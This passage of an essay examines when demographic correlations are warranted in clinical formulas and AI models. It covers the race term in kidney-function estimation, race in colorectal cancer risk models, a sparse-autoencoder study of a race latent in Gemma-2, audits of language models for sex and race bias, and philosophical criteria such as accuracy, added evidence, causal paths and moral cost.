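One possible fix is to require invariance only among patients with the same diagnosis. Ill men and ill women would then have the same distribution of vectors, as would healthy men and healthy women. This allows for differences in prevalence, but it conflicts with *calibration*, which requires that a given risk score mean the same risk in every group. Suppose that 20% of women and 2% of men have a disease, and that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones of either sex have a certain vector. Then 67% of the women with that vector are ill, compared with only 14% of the men. A model that uses only the vector has to give both groups the same risk score.

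Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ in how ill they are. If women with a disease tend to have a more severe form than men, an invariant representation has to give some severely ill women the same vectors as mildly ill men. To do this, the network must treat similar patients differently according to sex, which invariance was supposed to prevent.

Petersen and colleagues then consider another requirement, that a model's prediction should stay the same if only the patient's sex changed. For a chest X-ray, it isn't clear what changing only sex would mean. Sex affects torso shape, organ size, tissue distribution and the way a disease appears. Changing all of these at once produces a typical image of the other sex, and the earlier problems return. If only some of them change, someone must decide which effects of sex a model may use.

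Encoding sex or race could even help. A model might learn the relevant physical differences as matters of degree, without sorting people into two sexes or a few races, and so work better for nonbinary and mixed-race patients. Petersen and colleagues call this an idealised view, but they cite one encouraging result, in which a network trained only to detect disease encoded much less about patients' demographics than one trained to predict them.

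Their argument is mostly mathematical and applies to strict invariance. They accept that a mild penalty on demographic information may be useful, and that invariance may be useful when a hospital has no diagnoses for a new group of patients. They also accept equal selection rates as a possible goal when resources are scarce. But they reject the inference from "the model encodes race" to "the model is unfair", and recommend measuring how well a model performs for each group of patients.

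### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors can't easily measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The first widely used formula, from 1999, included a term for race. If a Black patient and a White patient of the same age and sex had the same blood results, the formula gave the Black patient a higher estimate of kidney function. The justification was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", which *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes as a misconception without evidence.

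The race term affected access to transplants. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls below 20 units (*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*), so a higher estimate delays their start. In a group of Black patients with kidney disease, the term raised the estimate by an average of 4.8 units, according to *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race With Time to Eligibility for Kidney Transplant*. Without the term, the median time to reach the threshold was 1.9 years shorter.

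In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function (*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes the process). It recommended a formula that researchers had refitted without race in 2021. The US transplant network, OPTN, banned formulas with a race term in June 2022. The ban didn't help Black patients who had already lost waiting time, so in December 2022 OPTN approved a second policy (described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*). Under this policy, which took effect in January 2023, transplant programmes restore that time.

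By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time under the wait time modification policy, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, which summarises a study of 181,314 candidates. The study linked the policy to about five more transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings, according to American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*. Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. In an early monitoring report, OPTN warned that a fall in deaths on the waiting list might be unrelated to the policy, because deaths had fallen in all the other groups too.

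The new formula is not necessarily more accurate, despite the gain in transplants. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies with different results. In one, the formula without race sorted patients into stages of kidney disease about as well as before, though a modest bias remained. In the other, leaving out race increased bias and reduced accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine. *Cystatin C*, a review of kidney tests, reports that the new formula tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it in everyone else. This pattern is expected if creatinine differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to their kidneys, because a single formula has to compromise between them.

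Evidence on whether the race term makes estimates more accurate is mixed. In the study that found the 1.9-year difference, estimates with the term matched measured kidney function less well than estimates without it, particularly near the transplant threshold. An earlier analysis of the same patients found the opposite across the whole range of kidney function. Overestimates and underestimates both matter because doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses.

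So the muscle-mass explanation can be wrong even if the statistical difference is real. Measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates kidney function, may make the dispute unnecessary. Formulas that use it are about equally accurate whatever the patient's race, and both of the studies that disagreed about creatinine recommended cystatin C.

A growing number of other specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). However, McGovern notes in *From Equation to Equity* (2026) that even the new kidney formula has spread unevenly between health systems.

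### When leaving race out does harm

Zink and colleagues found a case in which removing race would probably reduce the number of Black patients recommended for cancer screening. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

One of the usual predictors is whether a close relative has had the cancer. Black participants developed it slightly more often than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but they were less likely to report such a relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know. Zink and colleagues infer that Black participants' family histories are less complete, so a "no" from them is weaker evidence of low risk.

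They built two models with the same standard predictors, such as age, screening history and smoking. The *race-blind* model used only these. The *race-adjusted* model also included whether a person was Black and allowed family history to have a different effect for Black and White people. The table shows the relative odds of cancer for people who are otherwise alike. Odds in the race-blind model are relative to its first column, and odds in the race-adjusted model are relative to White people without a known family history. The figure of 1.40 is the product of the published ratios.

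| Model and group | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, everyone | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Race-adjusted, White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Race-adjusted, Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

In the race-adjusted model, a known family history raises the odds by 80% for White people and hardly at all for Black people. The race-blind model has to use one intermediate value for both groups. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both.

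The difference affects who might be offered screening. In the half of the sample rated most at risk, Black participants made up 66.1% under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted model. They accounted for about 72% of the cancers. Including race barely improved the ranking of individuals: the probability that the model ranked a random person who developed cancer above a random person who didn't rose from 0.606 to 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing. Neither model was good at identifying who would get cancer, and including race helped mainly by correcting the average risk predicted for each group.

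Erasing race from a representation is different from leaving it out of a formula. The race-blind model could still use predictors that correlate with race, and as a result it selected too few Black participants. Full independence would require every risk category to have the same share of Black participants as the whole sample, which was 69%. Here, that would improve on the race-blind model but still fall below the race-adjusted one.

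The data-quality explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The results held up when Zink and colleagues added income, education and insurance, and when they recoded the "don't know" answers. None of these checks compares what people said about their relatives with the relatives' medical records. Zink and colleagues also warn that including race can do harm in other settings, for example if a model learns to predict a biased label.

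Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) found similar results in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They developed four models to predict whether cancer would return after surgery, using data from 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved the predictions for minority patients.

In the kidney formula, a race term made many Black patients seem healthier than they were and delayed their treatment. In the colorectal cancer model, a race term corrected an underestimate of Black patients' risk. A rule to always include race, or to always leave it out, would be wrong in one of these cases.

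### A race latent in Gemma-2

The formulas above have few inputs, so it is easy to see what the race term does. A language model that reads a patient's notes has no explicit race term. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for an equivalent inside the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, an open language model from Google.

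Researchers measured how strongly each of about 16,000 latents responded to hospital discharge summaries for patients recorded as Black or White, then trained a probe to predict each patient's race from those responses. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the latent that best predicted that a patient was Black responded strongly to phrases such as "African American".

The same latent also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy (gestational hypertension), and to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. It therefore mixed a description of the patient with medical knowledge and stigma.

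#### Turning the latent up

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the latent affects what the model writes by increasing its activation while the model read 500 short accounts of hospital stays. They asked the model whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activation of a latent for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

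Ahsan and Wallace's figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical effect, because they turned up the latent to a setting chosen to produce many "Yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. Turning it up may also have added a suggestion of violence directly, since the latent responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations as well, although they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race.

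#### Turning it off in invented cases

Next, the researchers asked the models to invent 500 patients with each condition and counted how many were Black. As remedies, they compared instructing the models to avoid stereotypes with setting the latent to zero.

| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients before | With the instruction | With the latent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
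| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace label these results "lower is better", but they don't say what the correct share would be. It is above zero because, as they note, gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids are more common among Black women.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If Black people make up a share $p$ of the population and a condition is $r$ times as common among them as among everyone else, their share of the cases is

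$$\frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}$$

About 12% of the US population is Black. If a condition were twice as common among Black people as among other people, 21% of patients with it would be Black. If it were three times as common, 29% would be. The 52% for gestational hypertension would be right only if the condition were eight times as common, and the 73% for fibroids only if it were twenty times as common. Ratios that large are unlikely, so turning off the latent probably brought the models closer to the truth. But an edit that produced no Black patients would get the best score on this measure, even though it would be wrong about both conditions.

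Matching the population may not be the right target either. Hansen and colleagues searched 1.2 trillion tokens of text similar to what language models learn from. When a disease appeared near a racial term, the term referred to Black people 46% of the time, although writers may often mention race only when a patient isn't White. The exaggeration was greater in GPT-4's output than in the text, most clearly for conditions such as hypertension, lupus and sarcoidosis. Hansen and colleagues still argue that no distribution of these mentions is ideal. One that matched the population exactly could leave small groups, such as Pacific Islanders, almost invisible.

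#### Turning it off in clinical notes

The last experiments used more realistic tasks. For three conditions, the model read an account of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk. Ahsan and Wallace prepared two versions of each account, identical except that one described the patient as African-American and the other as White. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which the right answer is always to give pain medication.

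The model's answer is measured as its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The racial gap in the table is this difference for the Black version minus the same difference for the White version. A gap of 0.2 would move a model from 50% to 55% "Yes". The last column shows how much turning off all the latents related to race (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one) changed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

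| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Change with race latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

The percentages are changes in the model's scores, so they don't mean that up to 3% of its answers changed. They also don't measure bias, since an edit could remove the whole racial gap while barely moving the overall scores, so Ahsan and Wallace measured the gap separately. Turning off the latents reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, but had no effect on it in the other three tasks. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks, but for cocaine abuse the instruction overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "Yes" for White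 patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easy to locate when a model generates a fictional patient, but is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts when the model processes real notes. If so, removing race would also remove some of those concepts.

For pain medication, any racial gap is unwarranted, because every patient in the cases should get the medication. The two models erred in opposite directions, with the smaller one favouring Black patients. For fibroids and gestational hypertension, the test can't show whether a racial gap is bias, because that depends on whether the question is about the evidence in the notes or the patient's actual risk. Ahsan and Wallace argue that the model should rely only on the patient's own history. But if the odds of fibroids were twice as high for Black women and two notes were otherwise identical, well-calibrated estimates would differ by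 $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in log-odds, which is more than the gap of 0.51 they found.

### Audits of diagnosis and pain treatment

Most audits of medical language models change a patient's sex or race and check whether the answer changes. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues tested four older models this way, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026). They used 50 cases from 44 specialties, which clinicians had written so that sex would not affect the initial diagnosis.

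When the cases didn't mention sex and the models had to guess it, all four labelled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that prevalence can't explain this, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But even at a ratio of 1.5, guessing "female" every time would give the most correct answers. When the models could decline to answer, they did so in 58% to 100% of cases. Most specialties had just one case, so the psychiatry result may come from a single patient described many times.

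In the main test, each model listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. Depending on the model, 58% to 78% of the pairs of lists differed by at least one diagnosis. Clinicians wrote the cases to be neutral, so a consistent difference between the male and female lists would be evidence that the patient's sex affected the diagnoses when it shouldn't have, at least if the clinicians' judgement also holds for the fourth and fifth diagnoses.

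Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Tsintsiper and colleagues don't report how often two lists for the same sex differed. The study therefore can't show how consistent the differences between the male and female lists were. Randomness probably explains part of the result. When they raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, although nothing about the patients had changed.

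Young and Matthews measured this randomness directly. They gave pain cases to 17 models, some in several configurations, and varied the patient's race and sex by stating them or implying them with a name. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man in the same case, and checked how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All differences in rated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, and nearly all those on the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point.

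The results for opioids are less certain. A smaller first study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Ahsan and Wallace found small gaps on Q-Pain that would be hard to detect in yes-or-no answers, so the two sets of results are compatible. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

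This audit can detect some unwarranted differences because Q-Pain's reference answer is always to offer an opioid at the low dose. If a model offers it to a White man but not to a Black woman with the same symptoms, the second answer is wrong. But the audit contains no case in which race or sex *should* change the treatment, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of sex differences could still pass.

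In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in 2,000 medical questions and treated any change in GPT-4.1's reasoning as instability. This kind of test can penalise correct reasoning. Hirsutism and a history of breast cancer were among the details that often led to changes. Hirsutism is male-pattern hair growth in women, so a model that reasons about it the same way for a man has made a mistake.

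*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has the same problem. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions, and the six models they tested changed 20.3% of their answers. No clinician checked whether the changes were justified, and the added description sometimes contradicted the question, for example when the patient was a newborn. Some of the changes may also be random. Young and Matthews cite a study of clinical decisions in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their answers when researchers repeated the same prompt.

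Comparing a model with its training data doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested how a model trained on hospital notes completes sentences about patients of different races and sexes. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes, which suggests that the model didn't simply copy its associations from the data. But matching the notes wouldn't make a model medically correct. The word "refused" was about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, and a model that reproduced this difference exactly would pass the comparison, even if the difference came from doctors' prejudice.

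An audit needs experts to judge when sex or race matters, so that it can separate warranted differences from unwarranted ones. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) instead asked models whether the patient's gender was relevant in 117 diagnostic cases, telling them to answer as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer in all three roles for only 59% of the cases, while GPT-4.1 did so for more than 90%. The study didn't assess whether gender was relevant to each diagnosis, so consistent answers could still be wrong, but Liu and colleagues plan to add expert judgements in future work.

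## Which correlations are warranted

There are at least four ways to decide which differences between groups a model should keep. One can compare the model with real-world frequencies, check whether group membership still helps predict the outcome given more information about the person, trace how group membership came to influence the outcome, or weigh the harm of applying a fact about a group to an individual. All four rest on premises that some people reject, and the four often lead to different conclusions about the same case.

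### Accuracy

The simplest criterion treats a correlation as warranted if its strength in the model matches the real frequency. For occupations, the usual standard is labour statistics. The argument has three premises:

1. A model should give each possibility the probability it has in the world.
2. If something is more common in one group than in another, its probability depends on the group.
3. A model that matches the groups' real frequencies judges people as accurately as its information allows.

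People who ignore frequencies make predictable mistakes. Gendler (2011) illustrates this in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* with an example from a CIA text on reasoning. An American pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter shot at him. In tests he identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So when he reports a Cambodian fighter, he has only a 12 in 29 (41%) chance of being right. Most people put the chance well above 50%. A model that ignored how many nurses are women would make the same kind of mistake.

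But the frequencies may themselves result from injustice, which casts doubt on the first premise. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member, and nearly all of its attendants were Black men. Her guess fitted the frequencies, but they were that way because the club had so few Black members.

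One reply is that the frequencies are still real. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, argues that social justice depends on acknowledging such facts. Part of the injustice of American imprisonment is that being Black makes a particular person more likely to go to prison. Someone who refused to apply the statistic to individuals couldn't say so.

The second premise assumes that we know which frequency to use. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy: Epistemic flaws with statistical generalizations*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is whether it carries over to new cases. A labour statistic about nurses can be accurate for the people who held that job in one country in one year and still be wrong for a novel set in an army hospital, or for students about to enter the profession.

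The third premise fails when a model knows something about a person besides their group. Suppose 2,000 Black men pass through the club's lobby, 1,900 of them attendants and 100 of them members. If 1% of the attendants and 90% of the members wear suits, then 19 attendants and 90 members are in suits. Only 17% of the Black men in suits are attendants, compared with 95% of all the Black men. Franklin was wearing a suit, and Gardiner adds that he was 80 years old, so the woman had ignored better evidence than his race.

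A model can also exaggerate a difference it has learned correctly. Suppose 90% of nurses are women and a model gives "she" a probability of 90%. If it always writes the most likely word, every nurse it describes will be a woman. If it instead picks pronouns at random with the right probabilities, about 90% of its nurses will be women, but it will be right about individual nurses only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, compared with 90% if it always writes "she". Anyone who adopts the accuracy criterion therefore has to choose between matching the frequencies and making the fewest mistakes.

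### Added evidence

The weakness of the woman's reasoning suggests a second criterion. A correlation is warranted only if the group still helps to predict the outcome once one knows the relevant facts about the person. In symbols, with outcome $Y$, facts $X$ and group $A$, the group adds evidence if

$$P(Y \mid X, A) \neq P(Y \mid X)$$

The argument for this criterion is:

1. A prediction about a person should use all the relevant facts about that person.
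2. If the outcome is equally likely for both groups given those facts, the group has nothing to add.
3. If the outcome still differs between the groups, membership contains information that the facts lack.

A well-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. A toy version with two departments gives the same totals. One department admits half of its applicants and the other a fifth, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women apply to the first, the overall rates are

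$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 44\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 35\%$$

Sex helps to predict admission if one knows nothing else about the applicant, but adds nothing once one knows the department.

The first premise is hard to apply because someone has to choose the relevant facts. If $X$ is the full text of a biography, it already reveals gender almost perfectly, so a separate gender label will add almost nothing to any prediction. A classifier that guesses "nurse" because the text contains "she" would then pass the test, since "she" is one of the facts. To catch this, someone must first decide that women's health is a relevant fact but pronouns are not.

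Equal outcomes can also hide unfairness, which counts against the second premise. Suppose a firm promotes women less often than equally good men and then chooses its directors strictly by seniority. Among people of the same seniority, gender doesn't help predict who becomes a director, but only because the unfairness occurred earlier, in promotions.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the records. If recruiters favour men, gender adds evidence about callbacks but not about ability, and this kind of bias in the recorded outcome is usually a reason to leave the attribute out. Bias in the recorded facts about a person can instead be a reason to include it. In the cancer model of Zink and colleagues, for example, race seemed to make up for gaps in Black participants' family histories.

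### The causal path

Accuracy and added evidence both depend only on how often things occur together. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proved that no criterion of this kind can always detect discrimination. They construct two worlds with identical data. In one, a person's group affects a qualification, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor is the qualification. In the other, the group affects the outcome directly, and the best predictor adds group membership to a second measurement. That sum always equals the qualification, so the two predictors give everyone the same score. If the qualification is a fair basis for decisions, the predictor in the first world is acceptable and the one in the second isn't, but the data can't show which world they came from.

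Kilbertus and colleagues start from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A *proxy variable* is also influenced by the attribute and correlates strongly with it, but shouldn't affect the decision.

In a graph for hiring, one path runs from gender through qualifications to the decision. Others run through the applicant's first name and through the style of the CV, and there may be a direct arrow if the employer simply prefers men. Most people would label qualifications as resolving and the first name as a proxy, but style is harder to label. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to unlabelled variables. A sceptic objects to every path from gender to the decision unless it contains a resolving variable, and so objects to the path through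 style. The benevolent view accepts every path that doesn't run through a proxy, so style may influence the decision.

The argument for judging correlations by their causes is then:

1. An attribute can influence an outcome along several separate paths.
2. People can judge each path by the variables that lie on it.
3. An attribute's influence is fair if it reaches the outcome only along acceptable paths.

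This gives an answer for Berkeley. If the choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap in admissions isn't discrimination. It also gives a clear test for proxies:

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

$R$ is the prediction, $P$ is the proxy, and "do" means someone sets the proxy by hand, for example by replacing the name on every CV. The distribution of predictions should be the same whichever name is used. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses a similar hiring graph, in which setting the proxy by hand removes the arrow from gender to the proxy.

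This approach also reveals a problem with erasing gender first. Suppose an interview score $X$ depends partly on qualifications $E$ and partly, through the interviewers' bias, on gender:

$$X = 3E + 2A + \text{noise}$$

where $A$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. A model that has access to gender can subtract two points from each man's score and use the rest. Without gender, this linear model can rule out the biased part only by ignoring the interview altogether. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to the attribute can't remove its unacceptable influence without also removing acceptable influence.

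#### Is sex a separable cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the first premise. Causal graphs rely on *modularity*, meaning that one can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity makes no sense for sex as a social category, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what the category is.

They compare being a woman with being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the Resurrection help to make Catholicism what it is. A graph might instead show them as effects, with arrows from "Catholic" to each. By modularity, one could then replace Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. In the same way, part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people don't expect women to choose mathematics. If they did, "woman" would mean something different.

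In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's other example, an admissions officer rejects applicants because they have attached earlobes. This would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because no social pattern disadvantages people with attached earlobes. Removing all the social patterns from sex to isolate its "direct effect" also removes what made sex discrimination so serious. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore doubt that it helps to ask how Berkeley would have treated women in a world where as many women as men applied to study mathematics.

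Kilbertus and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that it's hard to say what changing a person's gender or race would involve, which is one reason they work with proxies. Swapping the name on a CV, for example, is a well-defined experiment. The objection is much more damaging for variables such as career goals or style, because calling them "resolving" or "proxy" variables assumes that one can separate gender from its social meaning.

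The other two premises can also be disputed. By definition, a variable is resolving if people accept its influence, so the graph can't settle a disagreement about whether they should. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from mathematics may refuse to treat the choice of department as resolving. And even if every path looks acceptable, the graph may omit one. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a valid graph.

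### Moral cost

Some philosophers think that an accurate and well-supported belief can still wrong the person it is about. If so, the first three criteria are not enough. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, describes a waiter called Spencer who expects a Black diner to tip less than the white diners. He cites studies in which Black diners tipped less on average, and says he bears nobody any ill will. Basu wants to explain what is wrong with his belief without assuming that he is lying or reasoning badly. The argument, adapted to correlations, is:

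1. People can wrong one another by what they believe, and not only by what they say or do.
2. A belief about someone that relies on their group can do this even if the evidence supports it.
3. This wrong is a reason not to rely on the correlation, however accurate it is.

Basu gives the example of a security guard who believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He dislikes his employer, so he lets her go and treats her exactly as he would if he thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks he still wrongs her, because we care what people believe about us.

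Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Philosophie.ch (2022) lists four views of the woman at the Cosmos Club. The first is that her belief was rational and she was wrong only to act on it. The second is that the belief was rational, but she had a moral duty not to hold it. The third is that statistics alone never justify a belief about an individual. The fourth, *moral encroachment*, is that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake morally. Basu defends a version in *Radical moral encroachment* (2019) in which the stakes include the risk that the belief itself wrongs someone, as well as the risk of being mistaken.

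In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny the first premise. They think beliefs wrong people only because of something else, such as a racist attitude or a failure to look for evidence. They also show that moral encroachment doesn't explain the cases that motivate it. Suppose you have given up drinking, and someone spills wine on your sleeve. Your partner smells it and goes from 10% to 80% confident that you are drinking again, but doesn't form a definite belief. You would still be hurt, and moral encroachment doesn't explain why, because a higher standard for definite beliefs doesn't rule out a change in confidence.

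Gardiner disputes the second premise. Spencer's statistics might support "he will probably tip less" but not "he will tip less". If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Gardiner also argues that real people who reason like Spencer tend to overrate race and ignore better evidence, so an ordinary error in reasoning would explain what is wrong with their beliefs. Basu accepts that most such people make errors of this kind, but the two disagree about whether anything would be wrong with the rare person who didn't.

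As for the third premise, ignoring a correlation has drawbacks too. Gendler concludes that in a society structured by race, it seems impossible to be "both rational and equitable", because people must either ignore some of the statistics or learn them and then control the associations they create. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism*, however, concludes that people can avoid these drawbacks by changing their local environments. Madva, in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, asks whether people should try to erase their knowledge of stereotypes, since merely knowing them seems to make biased behaviour more likely. An engineer can try this with a neural network, but it causes some collateral loss.

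Basu's argument is about people, and it doesn't follow that an association inside a network can wrong anybody. But one can apply the idea of moral stakes to what a model writes without settling that. Suppose that wrongly treating a guest as staff is $C$ times as bad as wrongly treating an attendant as a guest. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, one should treat someone as staff only if the probability that they are staff exceeds

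$$\frac{C}{1 + C}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If the first is nine times as bad as the second, it is 90%. The estimated probability is the same in both cases, and only the threshold for acting on it changes.

### Five cases

The table applies the four criteria to five cases. In the second, a classifier uses the phrase "women's health" to help predict a person's profession. In the third and fourth, a model estimates whether a Black woman has uterine fibroids. In the fifth, an employer ranking applicants for nursing jobs could use their gender.

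| Case | Accuracy | Added evidence | Causal path | Moral cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" for an unnamed nurse | Warranted at the real rate | Warranted if the text has no other clue | No clear answer | Better to write "they" |
| "Women's health" in a biography | Warranted | Warranted if it predicts the job among women and among men | Warranted if the field of work is resolving | Low |
| Fibroids, history known | Warranted at the rate for patients with that history | Warranted if race still helps | Depends on how one labels the remaining paths | Depends on what follows from the estimate |
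| Fibroids, only race known | Warranted | Warranted | Depends on how one labels the paths | Acceptable as a first estimate |
| Hiring screen | Not warranted by labour statistics | Depends on the records | Warranted only through qualifications | High |

The criteria come closest to agreeing on the phrase "women's health". It describes the person's work, and using it insults nobody, so on almost any view, removing it because it correlates with gender is a collateral loss. But the phrase acts as a proxy if the classifier uses it only to infer that the person is a woman and then predicts her job from her gender.

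For the unnamed nurse, the disagreement is mostly about how to weigh accuracy against the moral objections to guessing. A model that writes "she" will usually be right, but it treats a probability as a fact. In English, the model can easily avoid guessing by writing "they". In German, it may have to give both the male and the female word for "doctor". The causal criterion helps little here because it is designed for judging how gender influences a prediction about something else, and the model is predicting gender itself.

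The two fibroids cases differ in how much race adds to the individual evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of other patients have fibroids and that the odds are twice as high for Black patients, which makes their rate 33%. If nothing else is known, the estimates should differ by 13 percentage points. Suppose also that both patients have had a scan that detects 90% of fibroids and wrongly reports them in 5% of patients without them. After a negative scan, the probabilities are 5.0% for the Black patient and 2.6% for the other. Race still doubles the odds, but the difference is now only 2.4 points, which may be too small to change the treatment. The rule "ignore race once the history is known" is therefore roughly right if the history includes a good test, but could be badly wrong if it includes only a few vague symptoms.

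The moral harm depends on what the doctor does next. If a higher estimate leads to a scan, the patient may benefit. But the estimate could harm her if the doctor treats it as a diagnosis and stops looking for other causes of her pain. When a model has only the patient's race, it should request more information. Gardiner suggests that settling on a belief from weak evidence is often a mistake when better evidence is easy to get.

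For the hiring screen, labour statistics give the share of nurses who are women, but the employer needs to know how likely a particular woman or man is to be a good nurse. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply, and 60% of each group are suitable. Then 54 of the 60 suitable applicants are women, which is 90%, but a man is as likely to be suitable as a woman. Ranking women higher because most nurses are women would confuse these two probabilities. Gender might still help to predict whom the employer hired in the past, so the added-evidence criterion would support using it unless someone noticed that the records were biased.

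### Who decides

In hiring, an employer in the United States can't defend the direct use of gender just by proving that it makes predictions more accurate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote the American civil rights statute, under which an employment practice is unlawful if sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. The law is less help with CV style, where someone still has to decide whether the style is relevant to the job.

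In medicine, doctors can judge whether a correlation has a plausible basis and how much harm an error would do, but patients bear the consequences and may weigh them differently. No one has obvious authority to judge the correlations in everyday language. In practice, the developer decides which ones are warranted, often by choosing a benchmark whose creators have already decided.

Asking the public doesn't remove the problem. Crowd workers in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study disagreed about whether hairdresser/barber was a stereotype. Gendler describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods. When they learned that the risk correlated with race, many of them, especially liberals, rejected the same statistics. They may have had good reasons, since past discrimination could explain why the risks differed. But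 the standard a survey produced would have depended on whether it mentioned race.

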